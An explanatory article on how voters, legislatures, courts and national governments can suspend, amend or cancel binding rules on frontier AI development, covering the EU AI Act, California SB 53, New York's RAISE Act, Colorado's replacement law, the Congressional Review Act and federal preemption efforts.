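# Popular, legislative and judicial override of binding rules on frontier AI development

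## What an override is, and which frontier AI rules it can reach

An override is a decision to suspend, change or cancel a rule or project that has already won approval. Voters can reject a law in a referendum, a legislature can repeal it, a court can block its enforcement or strike it down, and a national government can displace a state's law. These powers are old, and people have used them against power plants, pipelines and a nuclear waste site that authorities had already approved. Their use on AI rules is recent because the rules are new. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California and New York passed laws on the most capable AI systems in 2025, and Illinois passed one in 2026.

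A binding rule is a statute, regulation, order or treaty duty that a court or public authority can enforce. Companies also make safety promises, and governments publish frameworks that companies may ignore. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) follows the customary usage in calling rules backed by penalties "hard law" and voluntary ones "soft law". Its main example of soft law is the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which lets companies submit unreleased models for federal review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Both Liu and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* read the order as setting no penalty for refusal and ruling out mandatory licensing. Developers may therefore already decline the review, so cancelling the order would not free them from any duty.

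Approval is the act that gives a rule or project its legal standing, such as a governor's signature on a bill, an agency's adoption of a regulation, or a regulator's grant of a permit. It often comes well before the rule takes effect. The New York and Illinois laws have both been approved, but their duties do not begin until January 1, 2027. An override before that date would prevent the duties from ever binding anyone.

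### Frontier AI and the laws that cover it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adopts a definition under which a frontier model must handle a wide variety of tasks and equal or surpass the most advanced models of the day. This definition is awkward for a statute because the models that meet it change whenever a better one appears. Legislators have therefore relied on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in single arithmetic operations. Caputo explains that larger training runs had produced more capable models fairly predictably, and that they needed scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which regulators could track. He adds that a high threshold kept the burden on a few rich companies.

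The European threshold is lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

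Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires them to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

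These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says its AI Office will still first hold technical talks with providers and use the new powers if those talks fall short.

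California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The statute, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. Any developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more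 than $1 billion in property damage.

New York and Illinois copied most of this. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that the governor signed in March 2026 has the same two thresholds and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly outside audit of large developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the audit as a first for a state AI law.

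| Law | Training threshold (operations) | Applies from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Highest fine for breach of the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10^25 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
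| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the European fine, and *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), from the California Legislative Analyst's Office, gives California's starting date. The table's fines for all three states apply only to the large developers.

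None of the four laws makes a developer wait for official permission before it trains a model. New York and Illinois come closest. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model there without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee, but the statement mostly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. Repealing any of the state laws would therefore end the required reports, audits and published safety plans, but it would not free developers to train models they cannot train now. Repealing the European law would also end the Commission's power to take a model off the market.

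The United States has no federal statute of this kind. Congress has not enacted any of the bills before it, including the FRONTIER Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, or the House draft that Maldonado discusses, which would write the 10^26 threshold into federal law. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, the Daily Herald reported.

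The number of models a fixed threshold covers can also change without an override. The Biden administration introduced the 10^26 figure in 2023, Maldonado writes, when no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Meanwhile, training methods that use less compute let developers build strong models that stay below it. Somebody will probably want to change the threshold, which would be a small override, loosening the law if the number is raised and tightening it if the number is lowered.

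The European Commission must itself adjust the EU threshold when technology requires it. It does so through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. In California, the Department of Technology may only recommend a new definition each year, and the legislature has to pass it.

### Four questions about any override

Overrides of AI rules vary so much that a single word for them can mislead. Four questions separate the cases.

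| Question | Possible answers | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Voters; the legislature that made the rule; a higher level of government; a court; the executive that issued the rule | How many people must agree, and how long it takes |
| When? | Before the rule takes effect, or after | Whether companies have already changed what they do |
| In which direction? | Loosening (developers become freer) or tightening (developers face more limits) | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
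| With what effect? | Suspend, amend or void | Whether the rule can return without a fresh approval |

An override need not affect a whole law. All three state acts contain a severability clause, under which the rest of the act survives if a court strikes down one part. SB 53 also has a clause that makes it give way wherever federal law preempts, or displaces, it. SB 53 itself displaces city and county rules adopted from 2025 onward on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so a town council in either state could not tighten these laws on its own.

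### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

The clearest American example so far involves neither a legislature nor a court. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 imposed testing and reporting duties on developers of large models, with one threshold at 10^26 operations and another for data centers capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. It also told the Secretary of Commerce to propose, within 90 days, regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity (Federal Register, 2023).

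An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and it can bind private companies only where a statute authorizes it. The Mercatus Center notes that Biden's order based the developers' duties on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defense. The order based its rules on foreign customers on a separate law on economic emergencies.

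Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office and nearly fifteen months after Biden signed it. The order had already taken effect. Trump revoked it as the next holder of the office that had issued it, without a vote in Congress or a hearing before a judge. This loosened the rules, since developers no longer owed the government reports under the order. The revocation also voided the order outright, whereas a suspension would have left it in place for later use.

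Little in the procedure required anyone to consider the reporting duty on its merits. The revocation came through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once, by Trump's count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The statement of purpose in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) opens with diversity programs and border policy. Congress received formal notice, but no request for consent, in a letter of March 17, 2025, eight weeks after the revocation took effect. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) reproduces the letter.

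Caputo, writing in the weeks after the order was revoked, found that many of the rules it had called for would stay in place until the responsible agencies rescinded them. To withdraw a regulation, an agency must usually publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. Repealing a statute is harder still, because it takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses without it. Trump could not have ended the order's reporting duty on his first day if Congress had written it into a statute.

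So the legal form of a rule determines how many people must agree to remove it. The Defense Production Act remained unchanged throughout. It provided the legal authority for the reporting duty, but the president of the day could choose whether to use that authority, and an order that depends on such a choice is, in Liu's phrase, "easily canceled with a signature".

A president can also reinstate such an order just as quickly. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in the order he had revoked, although model review is now voluntary. Legal form is not the only thing that determines how long a rule lasts, since a statute can be repealed quickly if its supporters lose interest, and an executive order can last for decades if successive presidents like it. But California's governor cannot revoke SB 53 alone, so a developer deciding whether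 to build a reporting system around it has better grounds to expect the duty to survive the next election than it would under an executive order.

### Stopping a project and lifting a restriction

Revoking Biden's order was a loosening override because it removed limits on developers, and repealing SB 53 would be another. Most overrides of large engineering projects are tightening overrides, which withdraw a permission that had been granted. A public vote that closes a nuclear plant, for example, withdraws the permission its owner received from a regulator to build or run it. Both kinds are called overrides because they undo a decision that went through the proper procedure, but a tightening override leaves the public with less of a hazardous activity, while a loosening override leaves it with fewer controls on one.

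If voters wrongly close a sound power plant, its owners lose their investment and customers may pay more for electricity, which is serious but mostly a matter of money and time. If a legislature wrongly lifts a rule that would have prevented a catastrophe of the size SB 53 describes, restoring the rule afterwards does not help the people already harmed. This is a reason to be more cautious about loosening rules than about tightening them, but how strong a reason depends on whether the rule would have prevented anything, and a useless rule costs money every year it stays in force.

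Voters can also tighten AI rules. In January 2026, the California Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed a proposed ballot initiative to create a state commission that could, in limited circumstances, delay increases in the capability of frontier systems. The measure would add limits to a field where SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. The office estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, most of it recovered from the companies, and warned that developers might change their research or investment in the state. A record of voters closing power plants is fairly direct evidence about a proposal like this one, but much weaker evidence about whether the same voters would lift an existing restriction on AI.

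## Repeal, delay and veto by the legislature that made the rules

A legislature can repeal or amend its own statutes by the procedure it used to pass them, which in most democracies requires only a simple majority. If two statutes conflict, courts apply the later one. None of the four frontier AI laws sets a stricter procedure for its own amendment, and scholars dispute whether a legislature may bind its successors.

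A bare legislative majority often needs someone else's consent to repeal or amend a rule. An American governor can veto a repeal just like any other bill. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can block the repeal of a statute that it could not have passed on its own. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, cannot amend the AI Act until the European Commission proposes an amendment.

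Legislators in Colorado, the EU and New York have already reopened AI laws that they had only recently passed.

### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It regulated high-risk uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, and had no special rules for frontier models. It targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from using an AI system. According to Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law*, developers had to use reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, assess and manage the risks, and report any case to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

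Governor Jared Polis signed the act reluctantly, complaining of a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). He soon set up a working group to revise the act. It was due to apply from February 1, 2026, but in 2025 the legislature moved the date to June 30, 2026, to give the negotiators more time.

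Technology companies and trade associations pressed hardest for the change, but small businesses, hospitals and schools wanted it too. Businesses objected that they could be penalized for bias in an open-source system someone else had built. Roger Gose, the technology director of a school district, told Colorado Politics that small and medium-sized districts had neither the money nor the staff to comply. Consumer groups also took part in the talks, which lasted two years.

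A White House order of December 11, 2025, which directed federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, probably added pressure. But by then the governor had been asking for changes for a year and a half, and the legislature had already voted for the delay. A legal commentary on Mondaq nonetheless suggests that the order may have been the most important catalyst.

Elon Musk's company xAI then sued in federal court to stop the act. The attorney general joined xAI in asking the court to suspend enforcement, and the court agreed on April 27, 2026. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls this a temporary restraining order. Under the terms that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, the state could not open an investigation until 14 days after the court ruled on a later xAI request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covered any replacement law passed in the same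 session. No judge had decided whether the act was lawful.

The 2024 act never took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, became law in two weeks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced it on May 1 and passed it 34–1 on May 7. The House passed it 57–6 two days later, and Polis signed it on May 14.

| Subject | 2024 act | Replacement, from January 1, 2027 |
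|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care required | No separate duty; existing antidiscrimination law still applies |
| Risk management | Risk programs and impact assessments | Dropped |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | Dropped; companies keep compliance records for three years |
| Notice to consumers | Required before a high-risk system is used in an important decision | Kept in narrower form, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
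| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation until 2030 |

Developers must still give their business customers technical documentation. A person who receives an adverse decision can have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as commercially reasonable. The main loss is the duty to look for bias before anyone complains. The 2024 act would have required a company to test its hiring software for discrimination, whereas the new law mostly relies on a rejected applicant to read the notice and challenge the result.

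### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Parliament and the member governments adopted it in June 2026, according to the trade body Leaseurope. It entered into force on July 27, six days before many of the duties it postponed would have begun.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, as Colorado did, but does not abolish them. Stand-alone systems used for purposes such as hiring or education must now comply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2, 2028, a delay of 12 months. The reason given in the preamble is that late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance costlier than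 legislators expected.

The Omnibus loosened some other rules. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but only to take measures to support that understanding. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which takes some software out of the high-risk class. But it tightened the act by banning AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

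Legislators left the main duties for general-purpose models alone, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026 as planned.

The Omnibus did change some of the rules around those duties. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice for general-purpose models by implementing act, although providers can still rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate. The Commission's AI Office now generally supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model if companies in the same corporate group developed both. Previously, a single provider had to have developed both. This modestly tightens oversight of large developers with several subsidiaries.

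### New York rewrites the RAISE Act

New York did amend its rules on frontier models. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it in the new year. New Yorkers call such changes chapter amendments. They let a governor use the threat of a veto to change a bill after both chambers have passed it, because legislators who refuse may get no law.

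Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She first proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators then won back several stronger provisions. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for firmer rules. The state Senate passed the amendments 58–1 in January 2026, and Hochul signed them on March 27.

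The original act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computation to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act keeps the 10^26 threshold but applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company with less revenue that trains a very large model therefore has fewer duties than under the original.

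The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They removed a ban on deploying any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was probably the most important loss, because it would have let the state challenge the release of a model, while the remaining duties mostly concern what a developer must publish and report.

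Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and added the ownership disclosures and the new rulemaking office. The result is weaker than the bill they first passed but stronger in several respects than SB 53.

### How Congress cancels a regulator's rule

Once a legislature has given a regulator power to write rules, it can take the power back or change it by passing another statute. Some legislatures also have a quicker way to reject a single rule. In the US Congress this is the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which works as follows:

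1. The agency sends its finished rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The rule cannot take effect before then, and a major rule, such as one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, must usually wait at least 60 days.
2. A member of either chamber has 60 days from receipt to introduce a resolution of disapproval. Days when either chamber is away for more than three days do not count. The resolution has fixed wording and must reject the whole rule or none of it.
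3. Both chambers vote by simple majority. In the Senate, 30 members can force the resolution out of committee after 20 days, and debate on it cannot last more than ten hours. Opponents therefore cannot use the 60-vote requirement to block it, provided the Senate acts within 60 of its session days.
4. The president signs or vetoes the resolution. Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.
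5. If the resolution becomes law, the rule loses all effect, as if it had never applied. The agency may not issue another rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later statute allows it.

A president will rarely sign the repeal of a rule that their own administration has just written, so the act is mostly useful after the presidency changes party. If Congress ends its annual session within 60 session days of receiving a rule, the next session gets a new period to repeal it. A new Congress can therefore cancel rules that the outgoing administration issued in roughly its last six months, though the exact cutoff depends on the congressional calendar.

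Congress had overturned 20 rules by the end of 2024: one in 2001, 16 in 2017 and 2018, and three in 2021. It overturned another 16 in the first half of 2025, bringing the total to 36, and has since overturned several federal land-use plans. Nearly all of these rules came from an earlier administration of the other party.

These overrides usually loosen the law, but they can also tighten it. In 2021 Congress cancelled a Trump-era rule that had removed limits on methane from oil and gas operations, which brought the earlier limits back into force. This tightened the law only because a stricter rule already existed, since Congress cannot use the procedure to write one of its own.

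Congress has never defined "substantially the same", and the Congressional Review Act restricts judicial review, so agencies have had to guess how different a new rule must be from the one Congress cancelled. In 2017 Congress cancelled a rule that made oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. A statute still required the Securities and Exchange Commission to have such a rule, so in 2020 the agency adopted a weaker one. The ban on reissuing a cancelled rule can outlast the majority that voted for it, and a later administration that wants the original rule back may need a new statute.

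### Why Congress needs the president

Starting in the 1930s, Congress put clauses in many statutes that let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision by a vote, without the president's approval. The Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974 because it would cause extreme hardship, but the immigration statute allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse such a decision. In December 1975 the House of Representatives reversed the suspensions for Chadha and five other people, without debate or a recorded vote.

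The Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, so its vote was a legislative act. Under the Constitution, Congress can legislate only by passing the same text in both chambers and presenting it to the president. Two weeks later the Court applied the ruling to regulations as well, when it affirmed a judgment against a two-chamber veto of the Federal Trade Commission's used-car rule. The Congressional Review Act satisfies *Chadha* because its resolutions go to the president like any other bill.

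Justice Byron White dissented, noting that nearly 200 statutes contained a legislative veto and arguing that Congress needed it to control the powers it had given agencies. Without it, he wrote, Congress would have to either write hopelessly detailed laws or give up control over policy to the executive. That choice is difficult in AI law, where a detailed statute can soon be out of date. But under White's approach, one chamber could undo a safety rule on its own, so companies that opposed the rule would need to persuade only that chamber.

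### The European veto over the compute threshold

European law lets the Parliament or the Council veto executive action on its own, roughly the power that *Chadha* denies to each chamber of Congress. Article 97 of the AI Act sets the conditions for the Commission's delegated acts, including any that change the 10^25 threshold.

The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting the delegated act, then notify Parliament and the Council simultaneously. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If either objects, the change does not enter into force. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though earlier delegated acts remain valid. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

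Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, present or not, which is 361 of 720. The Council can object only if 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote to do so. In July 2022, 278 members of Parliament voted to block a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments, well short of the 353 then needed. The Council did not object either.

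| | Congressional Review Act | Article 97 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a rule | Both chambers together with the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | Parliament alone or the Council alone |
| When | After the agency has issued it, sometimes after it has taken effect | Before it enters into force |
| Can the legislature amend it? | No | No |
| Can the regulator try again? | Only with a substantially different rule, unless a new statute permits it | Yes |

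If the Commission raised the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, to match the American state laws, models between the two figures would no longer automatically count as posing systemic risk. If Parliament objected in time, the threshold would stay at 10^25. If the Commission instead lowered the threshold to 10^24, an objection would protect developers from the tighter rule. The veto preserves the existing threshold in both cases, so it favors safety only when the Commission tries to loosen the rule.

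Timing matters more than in the American procedure. Once the six months had passed and the new threshold was in force, Parliament could no longer object to it. Parliament could revoke the Commission's power over the threshold, but the new figure would then stay in place until an amendment to the AI Act, which only the Commission could propose, changed it. The Commission could still designate individual models below the threshold, so a badly chosen figure would not necessarily let a dangerous model escape the rules.

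The Omnibus has made Article 97 more important because it requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by August 2, 2027. These acts will limit some high-risk duties where other product laws already protect people equally well. Parliament and the Council will therefore have to judge a set of acts that loosen the rules, each within a few months.

### A frontier AI rule issued just before a change of government

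Two proposals in Congress show how the American procedure could affect frontier AI. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a licensing system that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a dangerous model. It would also let the government's AI testing center require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

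Both bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and neither is law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control the next Congress with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both numbers are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

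Suppose the SAFE AI Act nevertheless becomes law in March 2027. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, in this case in September 2028. In October the regulator issues a rule that limits how quickly developers may increase their models' capabilities. In November the other party, which promised to remove the limits, wins the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

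The rule reaches Congress with fewer than 60 session days left in the year, so the review period starts again in 2029. Both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval by simple majority, and the new president signs it that spring. The limits end after a few months, and the regulator cannot reissue substantially the same rule without a new statute. If the outgoing president's party had kept the White House, a veto would probably have saved the rule.

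The SAFE AI Act itself would survive. The new majority would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it. The regulator would keep its evaluators and could write a different rule. It could still issue an emergency order against a single dangerous model, because the Congressional Review Act covers only rules of general application. A new Commerce Secretary might choose not to issue such orders, or might lift those already in force.

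Under the MONITOR Act, the same vote could instead make it harder for developers to release a model. If the statute itself banned unlicensed releases and a rule explained how to obtain a license, cancelling the rule would leave the ban in place with no settled way to get a license until the regulator wrote a new procedure. Whether this happened would depend on the final text, but a majority that wanted to loosen restrictions on developers would need to check what the law required without the rule.

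The 18-month wait is meant to give the regulator and the companies time to prepare. In this example it also pushes the first important rule into the period when a new Congress can most easily cancel it. Sponsors could avoid this by shortening the wait or writing the main limits into the statute. Limits in the statute would be harder to remove, but also harder to adjust if they turned out to be badly designed.

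### Does delay correct mistakes or reward lobbying?

Supporters of easy amendment argue that legislators cannot foresee all the effects of a law on a new technology, and that they should repair a bad one before it does damage. Colorado's experience partly supports this. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the main sponsor of the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement. Schools and hospitals had complaints that were hard to dismiss as the self-interest of technology companies, and consumer groups helped negotiate the compromise. In Europe, companies faced a deadline for meeting standards that were still unfinished.

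Critics reply that postponing a law gives its opponents time to defeat it. Companies that expect a delay also have less reason to prepare, and their unreadiness then becomes an argument for further delay. Colorado's experience also supports the critics. Mondaq's commentary calls the business campaign against the act sustained and effective. The legislature postponed the act to give the parties time to find a compromise, which removed the duties that business disliked most.

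The European record is also mixed. In July 2025 executives from more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission first refused any pause, then proposed one for high-risk systems four months later. But it did not grant one for general-purpose models, and legislators added new bans to the package. Lobbying may well have influenced the outcome, but the missing standards also help explain why the high-risk rules were delayed and the others were not.

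However, a temporary delay can have permanent effects. The AI Act exempts many systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, for as long as their design does not change significantly. The European Union's amending regulation confirms that a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards. A company that launches hiring software for private employers in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting the requirements. Postponing the start date by 16 months extends this exemption to every such product launched in those months.

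The strongest objection to Colorado's decision is that the legislature replaced the act before any company had to comply with it, so nobody could check whether businesses were right to predict high costs or consumer groups were right to predict discrimination. A trial period limited to large companies might have provided some evidence while sparing the school districts. For frontier models, a trial might provide little evidence about the rarest and worst accidents, since a year without a catastrophe would not show that a safety rule was useless. But the trial would at least show what the audits and reports cost, and whether they revealed problems that developers had missed.

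## When a national government overrides state AI laws

A national government can also override a state's AI law without any vote in that state. In the United States, this is called preemption. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law and requires judges in every state to follow them. A single act of Congress could therefore override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Since 2025, the Trump administration and members of both parties have proposed several ways to override state AI laws, but Congress has not passed such an act.

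### How preemption works

Preemption is express when a federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces. It is implied when a court infers that Congress displaced state law, either because Congress regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room to regulate it (field preemption), or because state and federal law conflict. A conflict exists when nobody can obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one.

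If federal law required developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours and California required a report within 15 days, a company could obey both by reporting within 72 hours. To avoid the California rule, it would have to argue that the rule obstructed Congress's purpose, which is a vaguer claim and harder to win than showing that it can't obey both laws. A federal clause expressly overriding state reporting rules would make that argument unnecessary, though lawyers would then dispute what the clause meant.

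Some supporters of preemption rely on very little federal law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argued that one bill would let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation by developing voluntary best practices. The argument seems doubtful, because courts usually find field preemption where federal rules are binding and extensive.

An executive order can displace state law only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power, because the Supremacy Clause does not list executive orders as supreme law. President George W. Bush directed state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that his memorandum could not set aside Texas's rules on late appeals, because neither the relevant treaties nor any act of Congress authorized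 it. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law, but only within the powers that Congress has given the agency.

### The moratorium and Executive Order 14365

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace those laws, so the override would only have loosened regulation.

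Senator Ted Cruz recast the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, because a budget bill can avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement only if its provisions concern spending or revenue. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates opposition to preemption, since a compromise had just collapsed and Cruz himself voted for removal. But the vote showed that few senators would defend a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them.

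On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some money from BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband networks. This applied only to money left after a state had paid for the networks. The Commerce Department was to list the onerous laws, according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026).

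The order did not cancel any state law. The task force can ask a judge to strike one down, but it has to rely on the Constitution or an existing statute. A state that ignores the funding condition keeps its law but loses the money. The state could also challenge the condition in court, because Congress controls federal spending and the president may add only conditions that the program's statute allows.

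### Pressure on Utah and the FTC's theory

The administration also tried to stop a state bill, Utah's HB 286, before it could become law. The bill, written by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have covered developers that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and, for popular chatbots that children might use, child protection plans. Developers would have had to report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have had a right to sue.

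The bill cleared a House committee unanimously. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but the bill failed without a vote in Congress or a court case. This was not an override, because Utah had not yet enacted the bill. In June, Fiefia still won the Republican primary for a state Senate seat, beating a sitting member by 69.5% to 30.5%.

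In a legislative framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", while leaving states their general consumer and child protection laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. As Lennett notes, the White House also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, preferring existing regulators and industry-led standards. Congress could have followed this advice and removed state rules on frontier models without replacing them with comparable federal ones.

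On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that relies on implied preemption. Under the statement, federal law would displace a state law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which Colorado had already replaced, where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

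A policy statement gives an agency's reading of the law, which a court can reject. Trump's order had asked the FTC to consider state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs, on the ground that such laws might require deception. That theory would also be hard to apply to frontier laws such as SB 53, whose disclosure duties do not make a model's answers less truthful.

### A three-year freeze

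Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on the use of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among the laws the draft would displace. The document described the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws as "federalized".

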